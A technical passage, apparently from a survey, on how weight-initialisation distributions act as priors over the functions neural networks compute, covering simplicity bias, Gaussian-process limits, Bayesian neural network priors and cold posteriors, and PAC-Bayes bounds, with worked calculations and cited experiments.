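| Transformer of one fixed size | standard deviation between 0.5/√d and √(2/(5d)) | larger embeddings; output matrices ÷ √(2L) is common but optional |
| Family of models that differ in width | tune the smallest, then apply µP | separate learning rates for input, hidden and output weights |
| Family that differs in width and depth | as above | branches times 1/L (CompleteP), checked at two or three depths |
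| Any of these, as a PAC-Bayes prior | Gaussian weights without exact zeros | a fixed multiplier on each branch, in place of zeroed layers |

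## Finding out which functions the initial distribution favours

The rules so far choose the weights for the sake of signals and gradients. Each rule also fixes how often an untrained network computes each possible function. For a classifier one can define this exactly. Take a finite list of inputs, draw the weights, run every input through the network and round each output to a label. Two draws compute the same function if they give the same labels on the whole list, and P(f) is the probability that a draw computes the function f. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, write it as

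P(f) = ∫ 1[the network with weights θ computes f]·p(θ) dθ,

where p is the initial distribution and the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Without the rounding and the finite list, nearly every individual function would have probability zero.

### An exact case

A single unit with two inputs, each +1 or −1, and no bias labels each input pair with the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The four possible input pairs allow 2⁴ = 16 functions. If both weights are drawn independently from the same Gaussian centred on zero, the weight with the larger absolute value decides the sign of the sum, so the unit either copies the corresponding input or negates it. Either weight is equally likely to have the larger absolute value, and each is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the functions x₁, −x₁, x₂ and −x₂ each have probability 1/4. The other twelve, including AND, OR,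 XOR and both constant functions, never occur.

Any continuous distribution symmetric about zero gives the same result, because the argument doesn't depend on the variance of the weights or their Gaussian shape. The relative scale of the two weights does matter. If both are Gaussian and w₁ has twice the standard deviation of w₂, then w₁ is larger in magnitude with probability (2/π)·arctan 2, or 70%. In that case x₁ and −x₁ have probability 35% each, and x₂ and −x₂ have 15% each.

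Adding a bias from the same Gaussian makes more functions possible. If one of the three parameters (two weights and the bias) is larger in absolute value than the other two combined, the unit's output is constant, or it copies or negates one input. Each of these six functions has probability 10.8%, calculated from the solid angle of the parameter settings that produce it. Otherwise the unit gives one of the four input pairs a different label from the rest, as AND and OR do, and each of these eight functions has probability 4.4%. XOR and its negation still have probability zero because no single unit can compute them.

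### Counting functions of seven bits

For larger networks, one can estimate P(f) by drawing random networks and counting how often each function appears. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, did this for networks with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. Seven bits give 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3·10³⁸) functions, and this network can express almost all of them. They drew up to ten billion networks and found that some functions appeared many times. If all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice in that many draws would be about one in 10¹⁹.

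When they ranked the functions by frequency, the probability of the function at rank r was close to

P = 1/(r·ln 2¹²⁸) ≈ 1/(89r),

a formula with no adjustable constants. It gives the most common function about 1.1% of all draws and the thousandth about one in 89,000. Extended to all 2¹²⁸ functions, it spans about 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion draws can only show the top ten, so the rest is extrapolation.

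Every function with high probability was also simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured complexity with a Lempel–Ziv count. They treated the 128 labels as a string and counted the new patterns in it, so a repetitive string scored low.

A coding argument explains part of this. Suppose a short program can describe the architecture and the initial distribution. One can extend it to list the functions in order of probability and give the likeliest ones the shortest code words, so that f gets a code word of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. The program and the code word together describe f. If K(f) is the length of the shortest description of f, it follows that K(f) ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + c, where c is the length of the program, and so

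P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c).

Nobody can compute K(f) in general, so Valle Pérez and colleagues replace it with an estimate such as the Lempel–Ziv count and use the bound 2^(−a·K + b), where the constants a and b depend on the network but not on f.

The bound limits only the probability of complicated functions, so a simple function may still be rare. The bound would hold even if every function had the same probability, 2⁻¹²⁸, so it does not prove that networks have a simplicity bias. The evidence for that bias comes from the sampling.

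### Wide networks as Gaussian processes

Counting is impractical for problems much larger than this. A thousand images with two possible labels allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labellings, and random networks will almost never produce the same one twice. For wide networks, however, one can calculate the distribution.

The statistician Radford Neal found the method in the 1990s for networks with one hidden layer. The output for an input x is a bias plus a sum over the N hidden units,

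z(x) = b + w₁φ(h₁(x)) + … + w_Nφ(h_N(x)),

where hⱼ(x) is the pre-activation of unit j, φ is the activation function, and the weights have variance σ_w²/N. The terms of the sum are independent and identically distributed. By the central limit theorem, the sum becomes Gaussian as N grows. The same holds jointly for the outputs at any finite set of inputs, and a random function with this property is called a Gaussian process. Its mean here is zero, so its covariance K(x, x′), the average of z(x)·z(x′) over draws, describes it completely.

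Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extended the argument to deep networks by letting the layers become infinitely wide one after another. The covariance starts as

K₀(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w²·(x·x′)/d

for inputs of d numbers and biases of variance σ_b². Each further layer changes it by the recursion that Poole and colleagues used for the size and correlation of signals:

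K_{l+1}(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w²·E[φ(u)φ(u′)],

where u and u′ are Gaussian with the covariance of the layer before. For ReLU the average has a closed form:

K_{l+1}(x, x′) = σ_b² + (σ_w²/2π)·√(K_l(x, x)·K_l(x′, x′))·[sin θ + (π − θ)·cos θ],

where cos θ is the correlation K_l(x, x′)/√(K_l(x, x)·K_l(x′, x′)). The edge of chaos is therefore also a property of the prior over functions.

Deeper networks are more likely to give two different inputs the same label at initialisation. Two outputs with correlation c have the same sign with probability 1 − arccos(c)/π. For two uncorrelated inputs and a ReLU network with He weights and zero biases, this probability is 60% with one hidden layer, 84% with ten and about 95% with fifty.

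With zero biases, the weight variance does not affect these percentages, because σ_w² multiplies every covariance by the same factor and cancels from the correlations. This is true at any width, since multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number multiplies the output by that number without changing its sign. If the biases are random, the weight variance matters because it sets the size of the signal relative to the biases.

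The shape of the weight distribution also stops mattering as the hidden layers widen, except in the first layer, where the number of inputs stays fixed. Hanin adds that the biases have to be Gaussian, because each unit has only one bias and so there is nothing to average.

To check how well the Gaussian process describes networks of finite width, Valle Pérez and colleagues drew ten million networks with two hidden layers of 784 units and recorded their labels for ten MNIST images. The frequencies of the labellings agreed very closely with those of the Gaussian process. Under the Gaussian process, the probability of a labelling is the probability that a Gaussian vector has a given pattern of signs, which has to be approximated for larger sets of images. Two approximations that they tried on 1,000 inputs gave log-probabilities within about 10% of each other. For a log-probability of −300 nats,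 a 10% difference is 30 nats, or a factor of 10¹³ in probability, so such estimates can only separate labellings whose probabilities differ by many orders of magnitude.

### How far to the nearest different label

De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, used the Gaussian limit to prove a kind of simplicity that does not depend on a compression algorithm. Their inputs are strings of n bits, and they measure how many bits one has to change before the label changes. (The number of bits in which two strings differ is their Hamming distance.) For a wide ReLU network and large n, the nearest string with a different label is on average at least

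√(n/(2π·ln n))

bits away. If one flips bits in random order instead, the average number of flips before the label changes is proportional to n. In simulations with two hidden layers it was about n/3. For a function chosen uniformly from all possible functions, the averages are one bit and two flips. With n = 1,000, the random network needs about 5 bits and 330 flips.

A rough calculation shows where the proportionality to n comes from. Let Q be the variance of the output and F the function that turns the correlation between two inputs into the correlation between their outputs. Flipping one bit lowers the correlation between the string and its altered copy from 1 to 1 − 2/n. The output then changes by a random amount with variance

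2Q·(1 − F(1 − 2/n)) ≈ 4Q·F′(1)/n.

If successive changes were independent, their variances would add up to Q, the typical squared output, after n/(4F′(1)) flips. For ReLU the slope F′(1) is at most 1, so at least n/4 flips would be needed.

For other activation functions, F′(1) can be much larger. It is the product of the factors χ of all the layers, which is about 150 for 50 tanh layers with He's variance and zero biases. The rough calculation then gives about two flips for n = 1,000, the same as for a uniformly random function.

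Random ReLU networks favour functions that react little to changes in the input. These functions all have short descriptions, but many other functions with short descriptions react strongly. One example is the parity function, which reports whether the number of ones in the string is even. It takes one line of code, but flipping any bit changes its label. De Palma and colleagues conclude from the theorem that its probability is exponentially small in n.

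### Activation functions and the size of the weights

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, tested how much of the bias is specific to ReLU. They drew weights uniformly from Glorot's range, multiplied by an adjustable factor, and evaluated each network on a grid of points between −1 and 1. A network with two inputs therefore produces a grey-scale picture. They measured the picture's complexity by the average frequency of the waves that add up to it, the average order of the polynomials that add up to it, and how well it compresses.

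| Component | Complexity of the random functions |
|---|---|
| ReLU | low at every depth and weight size |
| GELU, Swish, SELU | low, rising slightly with depth and weight size |
| tanh, sine, Gaussian | rises steeply with depth and weight size |
| Width | no effect |
| Layer normalisation | removes the effect of weight size |
| Residual connections | very low for every activation function, at any depth |
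| Multiplying two signals together, as in gating | higher, even with ReLU |

Some of these weights are larger than anyone would use at initialisation, so the activation functions differ less at ordinary scales. Teney and colleagues also built a network without a preference for low frequencies, using a single layer of sine units with fixed input weights. Its random functions look like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but they found it useless in practice.

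Theoretical work supports the finding about S-shaped functions. *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (2019) analyses the covariance of wide networks on strings of bits and finds that a suitable weight variance and depth can make the simplicity bias of sigmoidal networks arbitrarily weak.

Mingard and colleagues used this weakness to vary the prior. They sampled 100 million tanh networks, each with seven binary inputs and ten layers of 40 units, at values of σ_w from 1 (LeCun's rule) to 8 (far into the chaotic regime). The bias weakened steadily as σ_w grew, but it hardly changed for ReLU networks.

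Mingard and colleagues estimate that at σ_w = 8 the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. But the average probability is only 3·10⁻³⁹, so each of those simple functions would come up about once in 3·10¹³ draws. Complicated functions are so numerous that they make up most of the draws unless the bias towards simple functions is very strong. The number of functions with complexity K grows like 2^K. If P(f) falls like 2^(−K), the two factors cancel and every level of complexity gets about the same total probability, which is roughly what they measured at σ_w = 1. If P(f) falls only like 2^(−0.8K), the functions at K = 100 together get 2²⁰ (about a million) times the probability of those at K = 0.

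Mingard and colleagues trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. For simple targets, networks initialised at σ_w = 1 made far fewer test errors than those initialised at σ_w = 8. Fully connected tanh networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 also generalised worse as σ_w grew. However, a larger initial scale changes the course of training as well as the prior, so these results alone do not show which change is responsible. Showing whether training preserves the initial bias requires separate tests.

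### Does the choice of distribution matter?

Valle Pérez and colleagues compared Gaussian and uniform weights at several variances and found "a very small effect" on the ranking curve. In *Points of non-linearity of functions generated by random neural networks*, Holmes (2023) did a similar calculation and reached the opposite conclusion.

Holmes considers networks with one input, one output and a single hidden layer of w ReLU units. Each unit has a weight a and a bias b, and its output bends at x = −b/a. The network's function is piecewise linear with at most w breakpoints, and Holmes computes the expected number between −R and R. The table gives the results for R = 1.

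| Distribution of the hidden units' weights and biases | Expected breakpoints | With w = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All uniform between −T and T | w/2 | 50 |
| All Gaussian with the same variance | w/2 | 50 |
| Weights uniform in a w-dimensional ball of radius T, biases uniform between −T and T | about √(2w/π) | 8 |

Holmes concludes that the number of breakpoints depends heavily on the shape of the region the parameters are drawn from, and not on its size. But the ball also makes the weights smaller relative to the biases. The squares of the w weights add up to at most T², so a typical weight is about T/√w, while the biases still range from −T to T. A unit bends between −1 and 1 only if |b| < |a|, which has probability |a|/T. The average of |a| is about T·√(2/(πw)), so the expected number of breakpoints is about √(2w/π), as in the table. Independent Gaussian weights with standard deviation T/√w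 would give the same count. If the biases also came from a ball of radius T, the expected number would return to about w/2.

The two results are therefore compatible. The shape of the distribution matters little in either, and scaling the weights and biases together matters little in Holmes's single layer. The ratio of biases to weights matters more, and it varies greatly between common initialisation rules. In the extreme case, He initialisation with zero biases, every unit in Holmes's network bends at x = 0, so the function has at most one breakpoint however wide the layer is.

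A ReLU network without biases satisfies f(cx) = c·f(x) for every positive c, so its label cannot change along a ray from the origin. This is a mild restriction for photographs, because it only means that brightening an image by a constant factor does not change its label. But when the input is a single number or the coordinates of a point, it rules out almost every function of interest. A description of a ReLU network's prior should therefore state the distribution of the biases as well as the weights.

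### Very deep networks and constant functions

A strong simplicity bias can also be useless for prediction. Lee and colleagues note earlier proofs that composing the covariance infinitely many times makes it degenerate. An infinitely deep plain ReLU network gives all its inputs the same label, so its functions are as simple as possible by every measure of complexity.

This is a good reason not to score initial distributions by the strength of their bias. It is a weaker objection to P(f) at ordinary depths, since even with 50 layers at He's point about 5% of draws separate two uncorrelated inputs. Conditioning the initial distribution on the training data also removes the constant functions once the training set contains two different labels, and the remaining draws are random interpolators. Conditioning does not help if the outputs are so similar that practically no draw fits the labels,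 as happens far inside the ordered phase.

### What counts as simple

The experiments measure complexity by proxy. A Lempel–Ziv count depends on the order of the inputs, and the shortest description of a function depends on the language. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) points out that one can always exchange an encoding that makes a given function short for one that makes it long. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) points out that any prior favours short descriptions in some code, because one can always give the most probable functions the shortest code words. If the code could be chosen this way, the statement that random networks favour simple functions would be empty, because it would hold for any prior.

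The claim that initialisation favours simple functions has content if the measure of simplicity is fixed without reference to the network. Lempel–Ziv compression is decades older than these experiments, and the frequent functions could have scored high on it. Valle Pérez and colleagues got similar results with the length of the shortest Boolean formula and with two measures of how sensitive the output is to the input. Teney and colleagues found that their three measures agreed closely. Parity is an exception, and Holmes gives another, a sawtooth wave, which has a short formula but is hard for ReLU networks to learn. Both are regular functions that change often, so "low sensitivity" or "low frequency" describes the bias of ReLU networks better than "short description" does.

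### When the target is not simple

A prior that favours some functions must give less probability to others, so it can't help with every target. After seeing the labels of 64 of the 128 seven-bit inputs, 2⁶⁴ functions still fit, and exactly half of them give each label on any one of the remaining inputs. Ebtekar and colleagues use this counting argument to show that no method of prediction beats chance on average over all possible targets. Consistent with this, Mingard and colleagues found that both of their tanh networks did badly on very complex targets, and that the advantage of the more strongly biased one shrank as the target became more complex.

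So the simplicity bias explains good generalisation only if we assume that real targets are simple in the same sense. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the name Occam's razor hides this assumption. In classical learning theory, a class of functions is simple if it can fit few possible labellings, and the training error of such a class is provably close to its expected error, whether or not the world is simple. Newer explanations, including that of Mingard and colleagues, instead rely on the simplicity of individual functions, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects this kind of simplicity to generalisation. They consider several ways to fill the gap, such as assuming that the world is simple or that people collect and label data in ways that create simple patterns, but endorse none.

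Ebtekar and colleagues give a different argument for a bias towards short programs. They prove that, when length is measured relative to the information already available, another method can predict better only to the extent that its code contains information about the data. However, their result concerns an ideal predictor that no computer can run. Random ReLU networks differ from this predictor, as shown by how rarely they compute parity.

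One can check the assumption directly for a particular data set. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated the probability that a random network reproduces 10,000 training labels from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) or CIFAR-10, with the classes merged into two. This probability fell by many orders of magnitude as they replaced more of the labels with random ones. The initial distribution therefore suits the real labels much better than random ones. An explanation of generalisation on these three data sets needs this kind of evidence, though it doesn't establish a general principle.

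A bias that suits the training labels can still be wrong for later use. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, trained networks to tell small handwritten digits from large ones when the digit's colour also hinted at the answer. Colour is simpler than shape, so their theory predicts that a network relies on colour when data are scarce and switches to shape when there are enough examples to justify the extra complexity. With still more data, it should start to memorise watermarks that the experimenters had added to the images. The trained networks followed this order. The preference for simple functions thus encouraged them to use one unreliable cue, colour, but delayed their use of another, the watermarks. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a trivial solution to a problem that has resisted solution for decades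 is probably a shortcut, so the prior for such problems should disfavour simple functions. An architecture can be given such a prior, and Teney and colleagues report that networks with a bias towards complex functions can do better on tasks such as modular arithmetic, where the answer changes with every step of the input.

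## Using the initial distribution as the prior of a Bayesian neural network

A Bayesian neural network applies Bayes' rule to the weights. Instead of one trained setting, it keeps the whole posterior p(w|D) that follows from a prior p(w) and the training data D. The prediction for a new input x is the average

p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, w)·p(w|D) dw.

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a deep network, so one averages the predictions of several networks with sampled weights. If three sampled networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the prediction is 0.6. The average is less confident when the networks disagree, which is the main advantage of the method.

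The usual prior is close to the usual initial distribution. Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026), in *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, describe the standard choice as independent Gaussians with standard deviation inversely proportional to the square root of the layer's width. They attribute its popularity to convenience, since hardly anyone has definite beliefs about millions of interacting weights. The scaling is better justified, because it keeps the outputs finite as layers widen and gives the Gaussian-process limit. With a weight variance of 1, a plain ReLU layer of 512 units would multiply the mean square of its input by 256.

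The biases need separate treatment. Initialising them at zero does no harm in gradient descent, but a prior that fixes them at zero would keep them there regardless of the data.

### The prior as weight decay

Weight decay is a penalty on large weights that most people add to the training loss. A Gaussian prior amounts to the same penalty. If every weight has prior variance σ², the negative logarithm of the posterior, divided by the number of training examples n, is

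(average loss per example) + |w|²/(2nσ²) + a constant,

where the loss is minus the log-probability of the correct label and |w|² is the sum of the squared weights. Suppose the training loss is an average over examples and the penalty is (λ/2)·|w|², so that its gradient is λw. Training then looks for the peak of the posterior with

λ = 1/(nσ²).

For He's variance, 2/fan-in, this gives λ = fan-in/(2n). With a fan-in of 512 and 50,000 examples, λ is 0.0051. A common setting for image classifiers is λ = 0.0005, which implies a prior variance of 1/(50,000 × 0.0005) = 0.04, about ten times He's variance of 0.0039.

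The coefficient depends on how the software defines the loss and the penalty:

| Loss and penalty | λ for prior variance σ² | He's variance, fan-in 512, n = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss, (λ/2)·\|w\|² | 1/(nσ²) | 0.0051 |
| Average loss, λ·\|w\|² | 1/(2nσ²) | 0.0026 |
| Summed loss, (λ/2)·\|w\|² | 1/σ² | 256 |

One coefficient for the whole network also implies the same variance for every layer, whereas the variance under He's rule depends on each layer's fan-in. For a first layer of 3-by-3 filters over three colour channels, the fan-in is 27 and the matching λ is only 0.00027. The correspondence does not hold for optimisers such as AdamW, which shrink the weights directly instead of adding a penalty to the loss.

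Training with weight decay finds only the peak of the posterior, which can be unlike a typical draw from it. If the data contain no information about some weight, weight decay pushes that weight to zero, but its posterior is the same as its prior, with variance σ².

### Cold posteriors

If the prior and likelihood are right and the computation is exact, predictions from the Bayesian posterior should be at least as good on average as those from any other use of the data. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that a modified posterior predicted better. They raised the posterior to the power 1/T, where T is called the temperature, and rescaled it. T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior. T = 0.1 gives a "cold" posterior, which is equivalent to counting every example ten times and dividing the prior variance by ten.

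With a prior variance of 1 and weights sampled at temperature T = 1, a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and a text classifier on IMDB film reviews both predicted worse than a single network trained with SGD. The image network improved markedly below T = 0.1 and still beat SGD at T = 0.0001. The text network did best between about T = 0.01 and T = 0.2.

The comparison with SGD was not quite fair. The image network trained with SGD used a penalty coefficient of 0.002, which implies a prior variance of 0.01 or less rather than 1. In the text experiment both methods used the same prior, but the SGD score came from the epoch that did best on the test set. Neither point affects the comparison between T = 1 and lower temperatures, which is the more surprising result.

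Wenzel and colleagues looked for the cause in the sampling method, the likelihood and the prior. On small networks with data generated from the prior itself, their sampler did best at T = 1, as expected, and agreed with a more exact method. They then drew image networks from the prior and ran the CIFAR-10 training images through them. Each network assigned most of its probability to the same few classes for every image. These classes varied between networks, so the average over 100 networks was close to uniform.

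With He's variance, draws from the prior still favoured a few classes, even when the biases were almost exactly zero. In a separate run with He's variance for the weights and variance 1 for the biases, the cold-posterior effect remained and overall performance fell.

### The reply about functions and prior width

Wilson and Izmailov answered that a strange-looking prior over weights is harmless if the functions it produces are reasonable. They attributed the class preferences to the scale of the weights, since large weights produce large outputs, which the softmax turns into probabilities near 0 and 1. A smaller prior variance spread the probabilities over the classes, and even with a variance of 10, the posterior corrected the scale after relatively few examples.

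This explains the extreme confidence better than it explains why a draw prefers the same classes for every image. In a ReLU network without biases or normalisation, narrowing the prior only rescales the outputs, so the probabilities become more even but each draw still ranks the classes in the same order. The shared preference depends on how strongly the prior correlates the outputs for different images. Wilson and Izmailov found that, for a small convolutional network on MNIST, these correlations were higher between images of the same digit than between images of different digits at every prior width they tried. This is good evidence that the architecture builds a useful measure of similarity into the prior, though MNIST is an easier data set.

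They also varied the prior's standard deviation on CIFAR-10 for a residual network and a VGG network, using a Gaussian approximation to the posterior. Very small values worsened results, and large ones made little difference. They report the best range as 0.01 to 0.1 in one place and 0.1 to 0.3 in another, so the optimum is unclear from this experiment. They suggest a default of 0.24, taken from ordinary weight decay, which corresponds to λ ≈ 0.00035 with 50,000 examples.

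Wilson and Izmailov also argued that a cold posterior is just the ordinary posterior for a different likelihood. Wenzel and colleagues showed that this is wrong for classifiers as stated. Setting T = 0.5, for example, squares the label probabilities, so a network's probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for two classes become values that sum to 0.82, while 0.5 and 0.5 become values that sum to 0.5. Turning these values back into probabilities means dividing by their sum, which depends on the weights, and this changes the posterior. Adding an extra class that never occurs avoids the division, but it is hard to defend that class as an honest belief. Wilson and Izmailov's more general argument still holds: every model is partly wrong, and there is no guarantee that T = 1 is best for a wrong model.

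### Long sampling runs

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tried to remove doubts about the computation by using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* HMC simulates a particle sliding over the posterior, using the gradient on the full training set, and accepts or rejects each proposed move so that the samples follow the posterior in the long run. The CIFAR-10 run used 512 specialised processors and took as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training. Different runs gave similar predictions for most test images, though some weights had clearly not converged.

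They trained all methods without data augmentation, the usual practice of adding shifted and mirrored copies of the images. The accuracies at T = 1, in per cent, were:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with corrupted test images |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6 | 70.9 |
| 50 separately trained networks, averaged | 88.5 | 77.0 |
| Independent Gaussian for each weight (mean-field) | 86.5 | 75.4 |
| One network trained with SGD | 83.4 | 71.0 |

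The ordinary posterior can predict very well. When Izmailov and colleagues reran Wenzel's code without data augmentation, the cold-posterior effect disappeared. Augmented copies carry some extra information, but the likelihood Wenzel used gives them no extra weight, so a lower temperature may partly compensate. Augmentation still improves accuracy considerably. Wenzel's SGD network reached 92.2% with it, more than HMC reached without it, although the two networks also differed in normalisation and number of training images.

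The width of the prior mattered little in experiments by Izmailov and colleagues. For CIFAR-10, they used cross-validation to choose a variance of 1/5, which is 14 to 58 times the variance of He initialisation for the 3-by-3 layers of a standard 20-layer residual network. Their Bayesian network beat SGD at every prior width they tested, and only very narrow priors clearly hurt performance. This is probably partly because the network normalised its signals, which makes the scale of most weights irrelevant to the output. On the IMDB task, accuracy stayed between 86.3% and 86.9% when they changed the shape of the prior. They conclude that the architecture matters much more than the prior over weights.

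The poor result on corrupted images shows a risk of wide priors. If a pixel is black in every training image, the weights attached to it never affect the likelihood and keep their prior distribution. Noise in that pixel at test time then passes through random weights, whereas weight decay would have shrunk them to zero. The same may happen with any pattern that is rare in training. Izmailov and colleagues found that lowering the temperature helped considerably here.

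### What trained weights look like

He's rule makes the first steps of training possible, but its derivation does not address the weights after training. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) examined the final weights of networks trained with SGD and no weight decay.

In a fully connected network on MNIST, the weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian, with more values near zero and more very large ones. A Laplace distribution, which falls off exponentially on both sides, fitted them better. In a residual network on CIFAR-10, the early layers had heavy tails and the later ones were nearly Gaussian. Weights at neighbouring positions in a convolutional filter were strongly correlated, presumably because neighbouring pixels in photographs are similar. The usual initial distribution has neither heavy tails nor these correlations.

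Fortuin and colleagues then built these properties into priors and kept He's variance as the scale. For the correlated prior, they set the correlation between two filter positions a distance d apart to e^(−d), which is 0.37 for direct neighbours and 0.06 for opposite corners of a 3-by-3 filter.

| Network | Prior that predicted best | Cold-posterior effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | heavy-tailed | gone with heavy tails |
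| Small convolutional, same data | Gaussian, slightly better with correlations | remained with Gaussian priors |
| Residual, CIFAR-10 with augmentation | correlated Gaussian | slightly stronger with correlations |

The priors ranked in the same order when the variance was four times larger or smaller. Without data augmentation, the effect in the residual network almost vanished, which agrees with Izmailov's result.

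A distribution can therefore work well for starting gradient descent but describe trained weights poorly. That does not necessarily make it a poor prior. In the small convolutional networks, the trained weights had heavy tails, but heavy-tailed priors did worse than Gaussian ones. SGD reaches only some of the weight settings that compute a given function, so the distribution of trained weights also depends on the starting point and the training method. The best evidence for a prior is how well the resulting posterior predicts.

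### Approximate inference as another cause

HMC takes too much compute for almost anyone to run on a large network, and work from 2026 suggests that the methods that need less compute create cold-posterior effects of their own. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) studied the mean-field method in linear regression, where the exact answer is known, in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*.

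A model with two weights shows the problem. Suppose the prediction is w₁ + w₂, each weight has prior variance 1, and the data measure the sum with an error variance of 0.01 but contain no information about the difference. In the exact posterior each weight has variance 0.50, but the two are almost perfectly negatively correlated, so their sum has variance 0.00995. The mean-field method has to treat the weights as independent and gives each a variance of 1/101, or 0.0099, so the sum has variance 0.0198. The variance of each weight is therefore about 50 times too small, while the variance of the prediction is about twice what it should be. Setting T = 0.5 halves the mean-field variances, which makes the variance of the prediction almost exactly right.

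Odgers and colleagues prove that, on average, the mean-field method overstates the uncertainty of predictions for inputs like the training data. Cooling can therefore bring an approximation closer to the true posterior, so a good result at low temperature is not by itself evidence against the prior.

Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared seven computationally practical methods on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors. Within each method, the four priors gave nearly the same accuracy despite their very different tails. The mean-field methods needed low temperatures and performed worst even at their best temperature. Methods that train several networks together and push them apart gave the best results and depended much less on temperature. The experiments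 used no data augmentation, so augmentation cannot be the only cause of the cold-posterior effect.

This limits the practical importance of Fortuin's earlier result but does not overturn it. Heavy tails helped with a careful sampler, and Fortuin's own mean-field runs also showed little sensitivity to the prior. Cheng and colleagues held the scale of each prior fixed, so their results do not show whether He's variance is a good choice.

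### Choosing a prior in practice

Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing the inference method first, then tuning the temperature on validation data before trying other simple families of priors. A Gaussian with He's variance is a reasonable starting prior, except that the biases need a variance above zero. Several larger overall scales are also worth testing, since ordinary weight decay and Izmailov's tuned prior both suggest a wider distribution. Before any of these steps, it helps to draw a hundred networks from the prior and run real inputs through them. If nearly every network assigns all the inputs to one class, comparing the outputs before the softmax shows whether they are too large or hardly differ between inputs. A narrower prior helps only if the outputs are too large.

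More elaborate priors make sense for particular purposes. Heavy tails are worth trying in a fully connected network with an accurate sampler, and correlated filters in a convolutional one. Arnstad and colleagues give each unit a random total variance and divide it unevenly among the incoming weights, so that most weights stay close to zero. Dividing it evenly would give each weight a share of one over the fan-in, as in the usual scaling rules. Their prior predicted about as well as the alternatives with far fewer effective weights, and it helped most on fairly small data sets with correlated inputs. In *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, Toure and Stephens (2026) build each weight matrix from two thin random matrices, which makes its entries dependent and saves memory. Their method often beat the mean-field method, but averaging five separately trained networks could still give better probabilities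 on ordinary test data.

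## Using the initial distribution as the prior in a PAC-Bayes bound

Unlike Bayesian inference, a PAC-Bayes bound requires only that the prior be independent of the training data, and He's distribution always meets this requirement. But for networks of ordinary size, using it with a Gaussian posterior around the trained weights gives error bounds far above 100%. Most priors that give useful bounds use only a single random draw from He's distribution.

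### McAllester's and Catoni's bounds

Let P be the prior, Q the posterior and n the number of training examples. Write R̂(Q) for the average training error of networks drawn from Q, and R(Q) for their average expected error. McAllester's bound, in the form given by Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, states that with probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample,

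R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2)/(2n − 1)]

for every Q at once. With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the terms other than KL would add only about 1.2 percentage points on their own, so for a large network the penalty is essentially √(KL/(2n)).

An early bound of Catoni's, which Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) analyse in *How Good Is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?*, is linear in the KL divergence:

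R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + λ·KL(Q‖P) + λ·ln(1/δ) + 1/(8nλ).

Here λ is a positive number chosen in advance. The best choice makes the last three terms add up to √[(KL + ln(1/δ))/(2n)], which is nearly McAllester's penalty. That choice depends on the KL divergence, which is unknown before training, so in practice one either guesses λ or accepts a slightly looser bound in order to search over a grid of values.

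### The proof, and where it needs data independence

Catoni's bound has a short proof. Let R(w) and R̂(w) be the expected and training error of the network with weights w, and define

g(w) = [R(w) − R̂(w)]/λ − 1/(8nλ²).

For a network w chosen before the sample is drawn, the training error is an average of n independent outcomes, each 0 or 1, and Hoeffding's lemma shows that e^g(w) averages at most 1 over possible samples. This remains true after averaging over networks drawn from P. Because P is the same for every sample, the order of the two averages can be swapped, so E_P[e^g], which depends on the sample, also averages at most 1. By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity with average at most 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. So E_P[e^g] ≤ 1/δ with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample.

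So far this concerns only networks drawn from the prior. A change of measure extends it to the posterior. For any Q,

E_Q[g] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[e^g].

This follows because the average over P equals an average over Q in which each network's term is multiplied by P(w)/Q(w). The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so ln E_P[e^g] is at least E_Q[g + ln(P/Q)], which equals E_Q[g] − KL(Q‖P). Substituting 1/δ for E_P[e^g] and multiplying by λ gives the bound.

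Swapping the two averages is the only step that requires the prior to be independent of the data. Q can depend on the data in any way, so any training procedure can be used to choose it.

### What a million weights cost

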